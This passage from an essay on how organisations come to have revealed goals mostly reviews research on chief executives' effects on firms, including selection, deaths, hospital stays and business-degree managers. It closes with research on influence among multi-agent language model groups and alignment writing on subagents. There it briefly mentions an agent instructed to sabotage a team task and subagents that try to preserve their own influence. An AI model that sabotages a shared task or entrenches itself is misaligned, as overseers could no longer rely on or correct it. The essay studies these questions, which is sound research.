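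A chief executive's effect can also be large but hard to predict if it depends on the firm's circumstances and a model has only a few earlier cases to learn from. A production specialist, for example, might help a lamp maker with a jammed factory but hurt one with dull products. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, a study presented at the business school CEIBS, tries to capture such matches by converting text about chief executives' careers and their firms' circumstances into numbers for a neural network. The study reports that adding the text raised the share of variation predicted in new data by 3.54 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from information about the firm in the text. The gain was also larger in more heavily regulated industries, where the theory of discretion predicts that chief executives matter less.

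### Judging chief executives by what they inherited

Hambrick and Quigley think the usual procedure makes the CEO effect too small. In the invented example, the lamp maker's second chief executive raised the return from 4% to 8%, but the procedure compares her with the firm's average of 6%, which her own results raised, so she gets credit for 2 points instead of 4. If her successor had kept the return at 8%, the average would have been higher and her contribution would have looked smaller.

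Their alternative, "CEO in Context", replaces the firm's average with two measures of the firm before the chief executive took over: its return on assets over the previous two years, and its market value relative to the book value of its shares, compared with others in the industry. It also replaces the long-run industry average with the results of the other firms in the industry that year.

The new method greatly changes how some chief executives rank. IBM's return was −4.4% when Louis Gerstner took over and averaged 5.2% over the next nine years. The older methods put him in the bottom quarter of chief executives, mainly because IBM did even better under his successor, while the new method puts him in the top tenth.

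For 830 chief executives at 315 American firms, the new method gave a CEO effect of 38.5%. Hambrick and Quigley's check against the discretion ratings of industries gave these figures:

| Method | Low discretion | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional decomposition | 17.9% | 15.6% | 21.5% |
| Multilevel model | 21.0% | 16.2% | 30.3% |
| CEO in Context | 28.3% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

Only the new method produced a steady rise, which is some evidence for it if the theory of discretion is right. But the method could still overestimate all three figures.

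Hambrick and Quigley's method probably credits chief executives with some lasting features of their firms. It puts the firm effect at 12.1%, compared with 29.8% under the traditional procedure. Suppose a firm always earns 8 points more than average, whoever runs it. Two years of past profits are a noisy guide to the future, so the statistical model might predict that only half of that advantage will continue. Each of the firm's chief executives would then get credit for the other 4 points. Hambrick and Quigley deny that their method automatically moves part of the firm effect to the chief executive, because results have to differ from what that person inherited. But in this example, results differ from the model's prediction even though they are the same as before.

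The number of predictors also affects this estimate. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, repeated the analysis with 33,996 firm-years, seven times as many as in the original, and confirmed that the method gives a high CEO effect. Correcting for the number of predictors markedly reduced the effect, to about a third of the total variation. The same correction would lower Hambrick and Quigley's 38.5% to roughly 30%. Keller and colleagues also found smaller effects in larger firms and where chief executives had served longer. The effect would shrink with tenure if part of it is luck that evens out over time, although chief executives who stay for fifteen years may also just be less unusual.

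### Private firms and public ones

Almost all of these studies cover publicly traded companies. Quigley and colleagues used Swedish government records from 1997 to 2013 to compare 178 such companies with 1,501 privately held ones, all with more than 250 employees. CEOs could have more influence on performance in private firms, which have no quarterly forecasts to meet and fewer rules about oversight, but they could also have less, because private firms tend to have less access to capital and a few powerful owners who can object.

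The CEO effect was 23.8% in the private firms and 16.6% in the public ones. Among 174 pairs matched by industry, size and profitability, the effects were 27.6% and 16.4%. In the full samples, the estimated spread between CEOs was also wider in private firms, with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points of return on assets compared with 5.0, so their larger CEO effect doesn't just reflect less variation from other sources.

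This is puzzling if concentrated ownership leaves executives little discretion. Perhaps private owners give more discretion to a chief executive they trust. But a private firm may also get a new chief executive because it has a new owner, and the analysis would then attribute the owner's changes to the chief executive.

Country-level estimates depend on which firms researchers include. *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* put the CEO effect in Swedish public companies at only 9.9%, but its Swedish sample consisted of 25 very large firms.

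The effect also seems to have grown in the United States. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) estimated it at 13.8% for 1950 to 1969 and 22.9% for 1990 to 2009. They argue that modern chief executives have more legitimate options, pay that rewards big risks, and shareholders who demand something new. If so, Pfeffer and Salancik's skepticism may have fit the firms of their own time better than later ones.

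### The chief executive and the rest of the team

Colleagues who arrived at about the same time as a chief executive may have produced some of the results that this procedure attributes to the chief executive. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOS and non-CEOS over firm performance*, estimated the effects of both groups together for 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top executives at American companies. Averaged across industries, chief executives explained 9.8% of the variation in return on assets and the other executives explained 7.4%. The difference was only marginally significant, and in one group of service industries the other executives explained more.

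Bolinger and colleagues then separated executives the current chief executive had appointed from those already there. The appointees explained 5.7% and the others 1.9%. Under chief executives who had served more than six years, the figures were 5.4% and 0.3%. This would fit chief executives gradually filling the dominant coalition with allies.

But the result could also simply reflect the number of appointees. After six years a chief executive has usually appointed most of the team, so the data include more appointees and fewer of the old executives. Each additional person adds a predictor, which can fit more noise. Bolinger and colleagues mention the growing number as one possible reason for their result. To show that appointees matter more as individuals, they would have to correct for how many there are.

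### From profit to what firms choose to do

Executives can change a firm's goals without changing its profits, so for studying revealed goals, it is more useful to measure how much a firm's choices vary with who is in charge than how much its profits do.

*How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) comes closer to this by examining corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for its employees, its neighbors or the environment beyond what the law requires. Such activity is voluntary, and in a 2007 United Nations survey 71% of firms named the chief executive as responsible for developing and managing it. Wernicke and colleagues applied CEO in Context to two widely used sets of ratings and found that chief executives explained about 30% of the variation in them. The share was similar for six areas, including community, employees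 and human rights, while the shares for firm, industry and time varied a lot.

This is better evidence that chief executives influence goals than anything in the profit studies, because a firm can choose to pay for cleaner factories but can't simply choose to earn an 8% return. These choices also involve conflict, since money spent on the neighbors can't go to dividends. The effect was larger for responsible activities than for irresponsible ones, perhaps because a chief executive can start a program more easily than stop a harmful practice, such as one that half the lamp maker's factory depends on.

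Wernicke and colleagues go too far when they write that chance doesn't affect how much a firm engages in social responsibility. A firm may cut its programs after an unlucky year, and the ratings contain errors. If an agency misjudges the lamp maker throughout a chief executive's three-year tenure, the mistake will look like that executive's policy. Their 30% estimate also comes from the method that produces the highest estimates for profit, so comparing it with Lieberson and O'Connor's 14.5% would exaggerate how much more chief executives influence choices than results.

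Researchers could apply the same method to choices closer to the lamp maker's dispute, such as the share of spending that goes to new machinery, new models or cash reserves. A large CEO effect on these choices would mean that the firm's priorities tend to change when its chief executive does. But if the owners picked the new chief executive to carry out their own policy, the calculation would still attribute that policy to the chief executive.

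## Whether executives cause the differences or are chosen for them

When owners pick a chief executive to suit a policy they already want, their choice can greatly distort the correlations between executives' careers and firms' strategies.

Suppose there are 100 lamp makers, and the boards of 50 of them decide to cut costs. Forty of these boards hire a chief executive from finance to make the cuts. Ten of the other 50 boards also hire a chief executive from finance, for unrelated reasons. Every firm whose board wanted cuts makes them, whoever is in charge, and no other firm does.

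| | Board wanted cuts | Board didn't | Share of firms that cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chief executive | 40 firms, all cut | 10 firms, none cut | 80% |
| Other chief executive | 10 firms, all cut | 40 firms, none cut | 20% |

A researcher who knows only the chief executives' careers and whether their firms cut costs will find that 80% of finance-led firms did so, against 20% of the rest. The two middle columns group firms by what their boards wanted, and within each column the chief executive's background makes no difference. But boards rarely publish what they wanted, so the researcher can't group the firms this way.

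This is selection, because the boards chose executives to suit a decision they had already made. Reverse causality could produce the same percentages. If a firm closes two workshops, its production department shrinks, and finance may then be strong enough to get its own candidate the top job. An omitted cause could do it too, such as a bank that forces a firm to cut costs and also insists on a chief executive from finance. In each case there is **endogeneity**, a link between the supposed cause and the unmeasured influences on the outcome. If β is what a finance chief executive really adds to the chance of cuts, and u is everything else that affects it, the researcher observes

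β + (average u in finance-led firms − average u in the others).

Here β is zero, and the part in brackets is 60 percentage points.

If the chief executives had been assigned by coin toss, about half the firms in each group would have cut costs, and the false effect would have disappeared. Comparing each firm with its own past is a much weaker remedy, because the 40 firms in the example may start cutting in the same month the new chief executive arrives, the board having made both decisions at the same meeting.

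### Managers who change employers

If executives have priorities of their own, they should take them along when they change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American firms, around 600 firms in all. In simplified form, they estimated

yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λₘ + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is a policy of firm i in year t, such as its dividends. The terms on the right stand for the year, the firm's permanent character, its current circumstances, the manager and random error. The manager's term, λₘ, is called a manager fixed effect. Only people who move allow this calculation, because the effect of someone who runs one firm throughout the data can't be separated from the effect of the firm.

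Adding the managers raised the explained share of variation by about 11 percentage points for both the number of acquisitions and diversification, 7 for dividends, and only 2 for debt. Managers in the top quarter added at least 0.44 acquisitions a year and those in the bottom quarter subtracted at least 0.49, compared with an average of about 0.7 per firm. Much of the effect on acquisitions and diversification came from division heads and chief operating officers, not chief executives. This fits the idea of a dominant coalition better than that of one person at the top setting the goals.

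Managers' styles also seemed to persist from one firm to the next. If a manager's first firm had one point more debt than its circumstances would suggest, the second firm tended to have about half a point more. Bertrand and Schoar then reran the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early. Almost all the links between the two firms' policies disappeared, so the second firm generally hadn't changed its policy before the manager came.

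That test rules out the possibility that a board changed strategy first and hired later, but not that it did both at once. Suppose the lamp maker wants to buy other companies and hires someone who bought four in her last job. The purchases will begin when she arrives and match her record. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives" and said they weren't trying to estimate a causal effect.

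Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found evidence that managers don't carry their styles to new employers, and argued that the F-test, the standard statistical test for manager effects, is inappropriate for this purpose. One likely reason is that firms' policies change slowly. If a firm's debt stays high for six years for any reason, whoever ran it then will appear to favor debt, much as lasting luck can make a chief executive look able.

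Fee and colleagues drew their main evidence from how chief executives left. After exogenous departures, which have causes outside the firm's own decisions, such as a death, firms' policies changed no more than usual. They found abnormally large changes after endogenous departures, such as a dismissal. We would expect this pattern if boards replace the chief executive when they want a different policy.

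Fee and colleagues suggest that executives' styles do affect policy, but that boards anticipate the effect and choose executives accordingly. Their evidence is that policy changed more after endogenous departures when the firm could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. If anybody could have carried out the board's plan, the size of the pool shouldn't have mattered.

### Deaths and hospital stays

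A chief executive's death determines when the job opens, but the board still chooses the successor. If it picks someone similar, policy won't change, even if chief executives have a large effect on it. Large changes in opposite directions at different firms can also cancel out in the average.

In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American firms between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. After the sudden deaths, average operating performance hardly changed, as Fee and colleagues had found, but individual firms moved unusually far from that average in both directions. In a tenth of cases the share price fell by at least 13% within four days, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Share prices tended to fall when the chief executive who died was under 59 and rise when they were over 65.

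The share-price reactions also predicted later failures, so investors weren't just reacting to a famous name. Over three years, the third of firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

Profits and survival are still not goals. Sudden deaths led to unusually large changes in dividends and cash holdings, and this result is more useful for studying revealed goals because a firm can decide both. The head of finance at the lamp maker would have fought over both. Jenter and colleagues found a less consistent pattern after deaths that followed an illness, and point out that Fee and colleagues had combined the two kinds of death. A long illness gives a board time to find a similar successor, which could explain part of the disagreement.

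These changes show that it mattered who had been in charge, but they don't show that the successor chose the new policy. Suppose the lamp maker's chief executive had hoarded cash for ten years against the wishes of a timid board. After his death, the board might pay out the cash before it had hired a successor.

Studying illness avoids mixing the effect of losing a chief executive with the effect of a successor, because the same person usually returns to the firm. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2011), in *Estimating the Value of The Boss*, matched Danish hospital records to 8,798 mostly private firms from 1995 to 2007. Chief executives were hospitalized for at least one day in 6.5% of the yearly records and died in 0.2%. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 4%. Stays of under five days had no clear effect, and neither did the hospitalization of other senior managers.

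The raw figures exaggerate the effect. Firms earned 9.4% on their assets in years when the chief executive had no hospital stay and 7.7%, almost a fifth less, in years with a stay of 10 to 19 days. Much of that gap apparently reflects lasting differences between firms or between chief executives. Comparing the same chief executive at the same firm across years removes those differences.

A failing firm might also make its chief executive ill. To address this, Bennedsen and colleagues used the share of Danish patients with the same condition who had long hospital stays. The length of a stay depends heavily on the condition. Among the chief executives in the study, about 33% of hospital stays for tumors lasted ten days or more, compared with 8% for conditions of the urinary and genital organs. A firm's falling sales can't affect how long patients across Denmark stay in hospital, although stress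 might still affect which illness its chief executive gets.

This is probably the cleanest evidence that a chief executive's work has an effect, but it reveals little about goals, because a hospital stay interrupts the work without changing the goals. While the lamp maker's chief executive is in hospital, she and the board still want what they wanted before. Profits may fall simply because nobody else can settle a dispute with the switch supplier.

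### Real successions and placebo ones

*CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of all Hungarian firms and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022. Short tenures make a chief executive's average results very noisy. To deal with this, the researchers randomly assigned fake successions to firms whose leadership hadn't changed and used them as a comparison.

To see why this helps, suppose we call a new chief executive "better" if the firm's average productivity is higher than under the last one. Some of the fake successions will also count as improvements, because results go up and down anyway. If productivity rises by 8% after the real improvements and by 5% after the fake ones, only the remaining 3% can be due to the change of person. (The 8 and the 5 are invented.)

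Koren and colleagues estimate that a better chief executive raises performance by 3% and a worse one lowers it by 2%. Changes of chief executive contribute 30% of the growth in the variance of productivity across firms during their first ten years. The effect of one succession is modest, but a firm can have several.

The placebo removes noise but not selection. Unlike a fake succession, which has no reason behind it, a real one may come with a new owner, a new loan or a new plan. Those changes could account for some of the 3%.

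Their model also assigns strategic decisions to the owner and operational decisions to the chief executive. At the lamp maker, the owner might decide whether to buy the automatic line and the chief executive how to staff it. This is a reasonable description of many small firms, but because the model assumes this division, its estimates can't be used to show that owners set strategy. If the chief executive talked the owner into buying the line, the model would not attribute that influence on the firm's goals to her.

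### Chief executives with business degrees

Most of these studies measure how well a firm does. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, come closer to measuring a change of goals because they examine how a firm divides what it earns. They compared firms that appointed their first "business manager", meaning a chief executive with a business degree (about 1,300 listed US firms and 2,366 Danish firms), with firms that never had one.

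| Five years after the appointment | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 6% lower | 3% lower |
| Labor share | 5 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Output, employment and investment | No clear change | No clear change |

The labor share is the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers. Value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services. "Lower" means lower than at comparable firms. Employers mostly let pay grow more slowly rather than cutting it in cash terms. Return on assets rose by about 1.5 percentage points in both countries, and firms paid more to their shareholders.

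Suppose the lamp maker earns $10 million after paying for materials and pays $6.5 million of that in wages. Five years after a business manager arrives, the firm makes the same number of lamps with the same number of workers, but pays only $6 million in wages. An observer would infer that the firm now puts its shareholders further ahead of its workers. It would be hard to explain this as better management, because the firm has no more money to divide than before.

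The American labor-share figure is the weakest of the four. The census data didn't include value added, so Acemoglu and colleagues measured wages as a share of sales, which fell by 1.7 points from an average of 26%. They called this a 7% decline and applied it to a typical labor share of 65%, which gives 5 points after rounding. Without the intermediate rounding, the answer is closer to 4. They also tested how much each result depends on assuming that the two groups of firms would otherwise have followed parallel paths. The American labor share was the only result to fail this test, because it had already been drifting downward.

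A change of chief executive alone doesn't produce the pattern. Pay didn't fall when one manager without a business degree replaced another, and in Denmark it didn't fall in the same way after firms appointed managers with economics or engineering degrees. These results don't rule out the possibility that boards already wanted cuts and chose managers who would make them, as the 40 boards in the invented example did.

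### Retirements and directors' degrees

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at retirements, which they defined as chief executives leaving at 62 or older, and in Denmark they included a few deaths. The results were similar. Wages fell by 3% in Denmark and 5.2% in the United States, although the American estimates were noisier. This makes it less likely that a crisis led the board both to dismiss the old chief executive and to hold down wages. But if all 100 chief executives in the example had retired on their 65th birthdays, the boards would still have chosen the same successors, and the difference would still be 80% against 20%.

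They needed an instrument, a variable that affected the choice of successor but had no other connection with wages. They used the share of outside directors who had business degrees, measured one or five years before the retirement. Such directors tend to choose people with similar training, as Pfeffer and Salancik would have expected.

Take two groups of firms whose shares of business-trained directors differ by 50 percentage points. According to the estimates from one year before retirement, the first group is about 29 points more likely to appoint a business manager. Its workers' pay then ends up about 2% lower. If directors affect pay only through this appointment, the effect of a business manager is

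2% / 0.29 ≈ 7%.

This is close to the 6% from the simple comparison. With the earlier measure of the board, the estimate was about 5%.

The calculation assumes that a board affects pay only through its choice of chief executive. But directors with business degrees may care more about labor costs, and a board can ask any chief executive to control them. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the make-up of the board didn't predict how pay developed before the retirement. Their estimates imply that, after a retirement, a board made up entirely of business-trained outsiders would lower pay by about 3% compared with a board that had none. Before the retirement, the estimated difference over four years was close to zero, but the margin of error was more than 6 percentage points either way, so the check could easily have missed an influence as large as the one they were trying to exclude. The corresponding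 check for the labor share was more precise.

Timing makes it even harder to tell whether a new chief executive caused the change. A board that wants to slow wage growth may wait for the old chief executive to retire because he won't do it. Wage growth would then stay the same until he retired and slow sharply afterwards, which is what the researchers found.

The study's supplemental appendix includes a second instrument, based on how the hiring of business managers spreads among firms of similar size in the same industry and region. It gives effects about 50% larger than the ordinary comparison. But firms in the same group may face the same shocks, such as a new low-wage competitor that pushes all of them toward the same kind of manager and the same wage policy. Controls for trends within each group reduce this problem but don't remove it.

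### Who benefits from a good export year

For a different kind of test, Acemoglu and colleagues asked what firms do with money they didn't expect. They predicted the foreign demand for each exporter's products as

Σ (share of its exports that went to a country) × (that country's imports from everyone else),

with a separate term for each product. Suppose 70% of a Danish lamp maker's exports go to Germany and 30% to Norway. If Germany imports 20% more lamps from other countries and Norway's imports stay the same, predicted demand rises by 14%. The lamp maker's chief executive has no influence over how many lamps Germans buy from Italy.

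When demand rose, value added and employment grew about equally under managers with and without business degrees. A 10% increase in value added per worker came with a 1.7% increase in hourly wages under managers without business degrees, but almost no increase under those with them. Neither group cut wages in cash terms when demand fell, so the wage difference comes from periods of rising demand.

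They also compared the same firms before and after they switched to a business manager. Larger numbers in this table mean that workers got more of the gain:

| Response of pay to export demand | Without a business manager | With a business manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages, all exporters | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Yearly earnings, all exporters | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Hourly wages, firms that switched | 0.034 | 0.017 |
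| Yearly earnings, firms that switched | 0.050 | 0.020 |

In firms that switched to a business manager, profit sharing fell by about half when measured with hourly wages and by somewhat more when measured with yearly earnings. What remained was still clearly above zero, although Acemoglu and colleagues say that profit sharing "ceases" after a business manager takes office. The estimated drop is statistically uncertain for hourly wages but much firmer for yearly earnings. The American results point in the same direction, but exports matter less to the firms in that sample.

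This test is very good at showing what happens to extra money, because the shock comes from abroad and foreign demand is more or less random. It is less good at showing why, because the chief executive's degree is not random. If the lamp maker's board hires a business manager and also decides to keep any future gains for the shareholders, the firm will share less of the next export boom, and the data will look the same as if the manager had made that decision.

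A business degree might also reflect what the manager was already like. An earlier version of the study used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of subject to argue that business education itself changes how managers behave. The 2025 version leaves this question to a companion paper, but reports that the effects were larger for Danish managers who graduated after 1980, when business schools put more emphasis on shareholders. Pay fell by 3.6% under these managers and by 1.1% under earlier graduates. This suggests that what managers learned affected their behavior, though the later graduates may have differed in other ways too.

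### The chief executive or the board

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some boards may appoint business managers because they intend to slow wage growth. They think the flat trends before retirement are evidence against this, and add that even such a board must believe business managers are better at the job. That is a fair answer for explaining wages, because the appointment would still be a cause of the lower pay. But the manager could be pursuing a goal the board had set, as would happen if the lamp maker's directors wanted lower labor costs and hired a specialist to achieve them.

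Suppose the assumptions behind the instrument based on directors' degrees hold, so that directors affect wages only through their choice of chief executive. The chief executive then causes pay to fall, but the make-up of the board caused her appointment. Whether the board also set the goal depends on what it expected her to do. Directors who were impressed by a candidate from their old business school may have had no view on wages. Or they may have asked for higher profits for shareholders and left the method to her, in which case only the decision to take the money from workers was hers.

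Evidence from annual reports doesn't settle whether executives cause the differences or are chosen for them. After a business manager took over as chief executive, the section in which management discusses the year's results put slightly more emphasis on shareholder value and cutting costs, with increases of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. These could reflect the new chief executive's convictions or what the board had hired her to say.

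The evidence from business managers' departures is more informative. If the manager was the source of the policy, it should weaken under a successor without a business degree. In Denmark neither pay nor the labor share recovered after such a change. In the United States the labor share rose but pay didn't, and annual reports continued to emphasize shareholders. We would expect this if the board had wanted the policy all along. Acemoglu and colleagues offer other explanations, including lasting damage to relations with workers. Firms that switch back are also often in trouble, they note, and can't afford to pay more.

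Chief executives do not seem to simply carry out what owners want. Bianchi and Luomaranta (2021), in *Agency Costs in Small Firms*, found that productivity in Finnish firms rose substantially when the chief executive and the majority owner became the same person. If hired chief executives already did exactly what owners wanted, combining the two roles shouldn't make so much difference. The gain could come from harder work or different priorities, but either way the owner hadn't been getting everything they wanted.

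Selection is part of what theories of power explain. Pfeffer and Salancik expected powerful groups to choose executives who would serve them, so a board that hires a finance specialist to cut costs is evidence for their theory. The same hire is a problem for researchers testing Hambrick and Mason's theory, which requires the executive's own outlook to make a difference.

To find out whether a goal came from the lamp maker's board or its chief executive, a researcher could start with the board's instructions to its recruiters and its arguments over the last two or three candidates. If every candidate had promised to hold down wages, the board had set that goal before hiring anyone. If the candidates disagreed about wages and the board chose between them on other grounds, the goal probably came from the person it hired. The best evidence would come if the chief executive died suddenly a few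 years later and the same directors had to choose again. If they picked someone with a different view of wages and let the next export boom raise everyone's pay, the goal of holding down wages had come from her.

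## Which parts of a composite AI system would set its revealed goals

A **composite AI system** is one whose behavior results from several interacting models, modules or internal processes. As with a firm, its choices may appear to serve a single goal even though its parts tend toward different ones. A developer can randomly assign the parts of some of these systems, whereas nobody can randomly assign chief executives to firms.

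Suppose the lamp maker uses several AI models to handle its orders. A planner splits each job into steps, workers price the materials and draft production schedules, a forecasting tool estimates demand, and a reviewer can reject the result. Anyone with access to this system can see which part does what. Other composite systems may exist inside a single neural network. Some theorists suspect that such a network contains **subagents**, parts that one can usefully describe as having preferences of their own, but nobody can identify these parts by inspecting the network.

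Suppose a system regularly refuses small orders for unusual colors. If it has visible parts, a researcher can investigate which one is responsible, but if it is a single network, the researcher first has to establish that it has parts in this sense.

### Whose view prevails among several models

When a group of language models discusses a question with a right answer, it is hard to tell whether a model prevails because it is influential or because it is right. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game that has no right answer. The game uses three meaningless labels, such as "fmhja", and 24 agents, each a separately running copy of a model with a memory of the last 20 labels it received. At every step, the program picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker outputs one of the labels, and the listener stores it and drops its oldest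 one. The agents run on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, with eight agents per model. Each model's agents start with memories full of a different label.

In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. With two labels and twelve agents for each, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time in the four families tested. But when three models of about the same size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, which isn't clearly different from chance.

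Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model repeats the majority in its memory. If 12 of an agent's 20 labels are "fmhja", an agent that copies its memory in proportion will output "fmhja" 60% of the time, while one that exaggerates the majority might do so 90% of the time. Other agents' labels enter its memory but change its output less. They call this tendency assertion strength, w, and model the share x of each label k as

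dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²),

where τ is time and the sum covers all the labels. A label spreads when wₖxₖ is above the group's average, which is the sum on the right. For three of Google's Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label has a third of the total, the products are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and the average is 1.02. The two larger models' labels should therefore spread at first, at the expense of the smallest model's. The largest model's label won 78% of these games. But the researchers estimated the strengths from the games themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

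If the result carries over to real work, a system that mixes strong and weak models may adopt the strong model's arbitrary habits. The lamp maker's system might quote delivery dates in whole weeks only because its largest model does.

On questions with a right answer, expertise does help. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that agents holding the correct answer had more influence than agents holding a wrong one. But Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, found that confidence was the main predictor. Their five agents answered multiple-choice questions and revised their answers over five rounds of discussion. They described each agent's revision as

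new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × average of the others],

where γ is the agent's stubbornness, α is the weight on its current belief, and the average gives some colleagues more weight than others. Take an agent that starts out 90% sure of an answer to which the others give 30%. If α is 0.5, a γ of 0.5 leaves it at 75% after one round, while a γ of 0 takes it down to 60%.

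The agents with the most influence on the final answer tended to be stubborn and confident, especially compared with their colleagues. Competence also helped, and influence also depended on the role in an agent's instructions, such as mathematician or careless student. A statistical model that used these and other characteristics explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It also classified agents as most influential or not with 90% accuracy, but with five agents, always answering "not" would be right 80% of the time.

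Telling a group which member is the expert may not be enough for it to perform as well as the expert. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a classic exercise in which people rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's ranking and the reasons for it. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. The other agents often proposed a compromise between their own ranking and the expert's, and teams that compromised more did worse. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. However, the tendency to compromise protected teams from an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking.

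These exercises used two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested newer models on harder questions. The largest loss they report, 41%, comes from teams that weren't told who the expert was, although they describe it as happening "even when told who the expert is". On that test, at least one member had the right answer to 47.5% of the questions, and the team got 28% right without being told. When told who the expert was on each question, the team got 36% right, a loss of about 24%, which was still better than the best single model's 29%.

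A reputation for expertise can matter in other settings. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) told models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same yes-or-no answer, which was right half the time. The models followed human experts more than they followed other language models. Perhaps the label has more effect here because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for compromise, whereas an agent ranking items can compromise by moving a heating unit from eighth place to seventh.

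The number of models that give an answer also matters. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that language models moved toward their peers' answers more than people did. But the majority doesn't always prevail. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes a small model that adopted one larger model's wrong answer even though four peers of its own size were correct. In another case, a five-sentence argument for a wrong answer beat several correct one-sentence arguments. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

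The agents in all these experiments speak on roughly equal terms, whereas the lamp maker's system gives each part a fixed job. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 pairings of a planner model with an executor model, which carries out the plan, on 84 office, banking and travel tasks. A weak planner reduced performance more than a weak executor did. A memory of earlier steps was essential for the planner but made no difference for the executor. This is evidence that the planner's position affects how well the system does what the user asked, but not that the planner sets the system's goals, because a planner that misreads a request can ruin the result without steering the system toward any goal.

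### Subagents inside one network

Agreement among visible agents may also conceal a difference inside one of them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. This shows that a model's output can leave out something still present inside it. It doesn't make the premise a subagent, since a person can also remember an argument without being torn.

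In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrated a system made of subagents with a committee that must agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so the committee won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one or the reverse. No utility function, which ranks all options by giving each a number, can describe these choices. Yet nobody can trick the committee into paying for a series of trades that return it to the pizza it started with.

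Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options, even incomplete ones. Such a system's revealed goal would depend on where it started. For example, if it started with a mushroom pizza and kept it, an observer would conclude that it liked mushrooms best.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth concluded that such a committee would tend to turn itself into a single agent. Suppose its two members, John and David, both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, the committee can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, which leaves both better off. To keep either from losing on the deal, they can let chance decide whether each veto lapses,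 setting the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Once the members have made every deal of this kind, they share a single ranking.

The argument holds only if members look ahead and expect the same offers, and the post discusses both conditions as open problems. Their deals must also be binding. Two people can sign a contract, but it isn't clear what would enforce one between parts of a neural network. Without enforcement, the vetoes might remain, and the system would keep favoring whatever it was already doing.

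Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, makes bargaining central in *Coalitional agency*. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves, and thinks that even "dumb" ones might keep considerable influence they secured before others became much more intelligent. Similarly, finance might keep its committee at the lamp maker after the firm has repaid the loan. A subagent that favored humans' interests might also gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague, and acknowledges that simple parts of a network are less likely to be aware of their own situation than something like a whole worldview is.

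### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a more exact model. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and treat a high probability as a preference. The whole agent combines them by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that subagent i assigns to outcome o, and βᵢ is that subagent's weight. The weights add up to 1, and Z makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

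Suppose one subagent gives option A a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, with B as the only alternative. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, A gets 0.8^0.6 × 0.2^0.4 ≈ 0.459 and B gets 0.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 0.348. Dividing 0.459 by the total gives A a probability of about 57%. Swapping the weights lowers this to about 43%. An observer who counted only the most frequent choice would think the system's goal had reversed, although neither subagent's preferences had changed.

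A member that can only veto can stop a move from B to A, but it can't make the system propose B, and it has no effect on proposals it accepts. In a logarithmic pool, by contrast, a member influences every choice, and strong opposition comes close to a veto. If the second subagent gave A a probability of 0.1%, the group's probability for A would fall from 57% to about 13% with the weights unchanged. A probability of zero would rule A out, but Lee and colleagues assume that no probability is zero.

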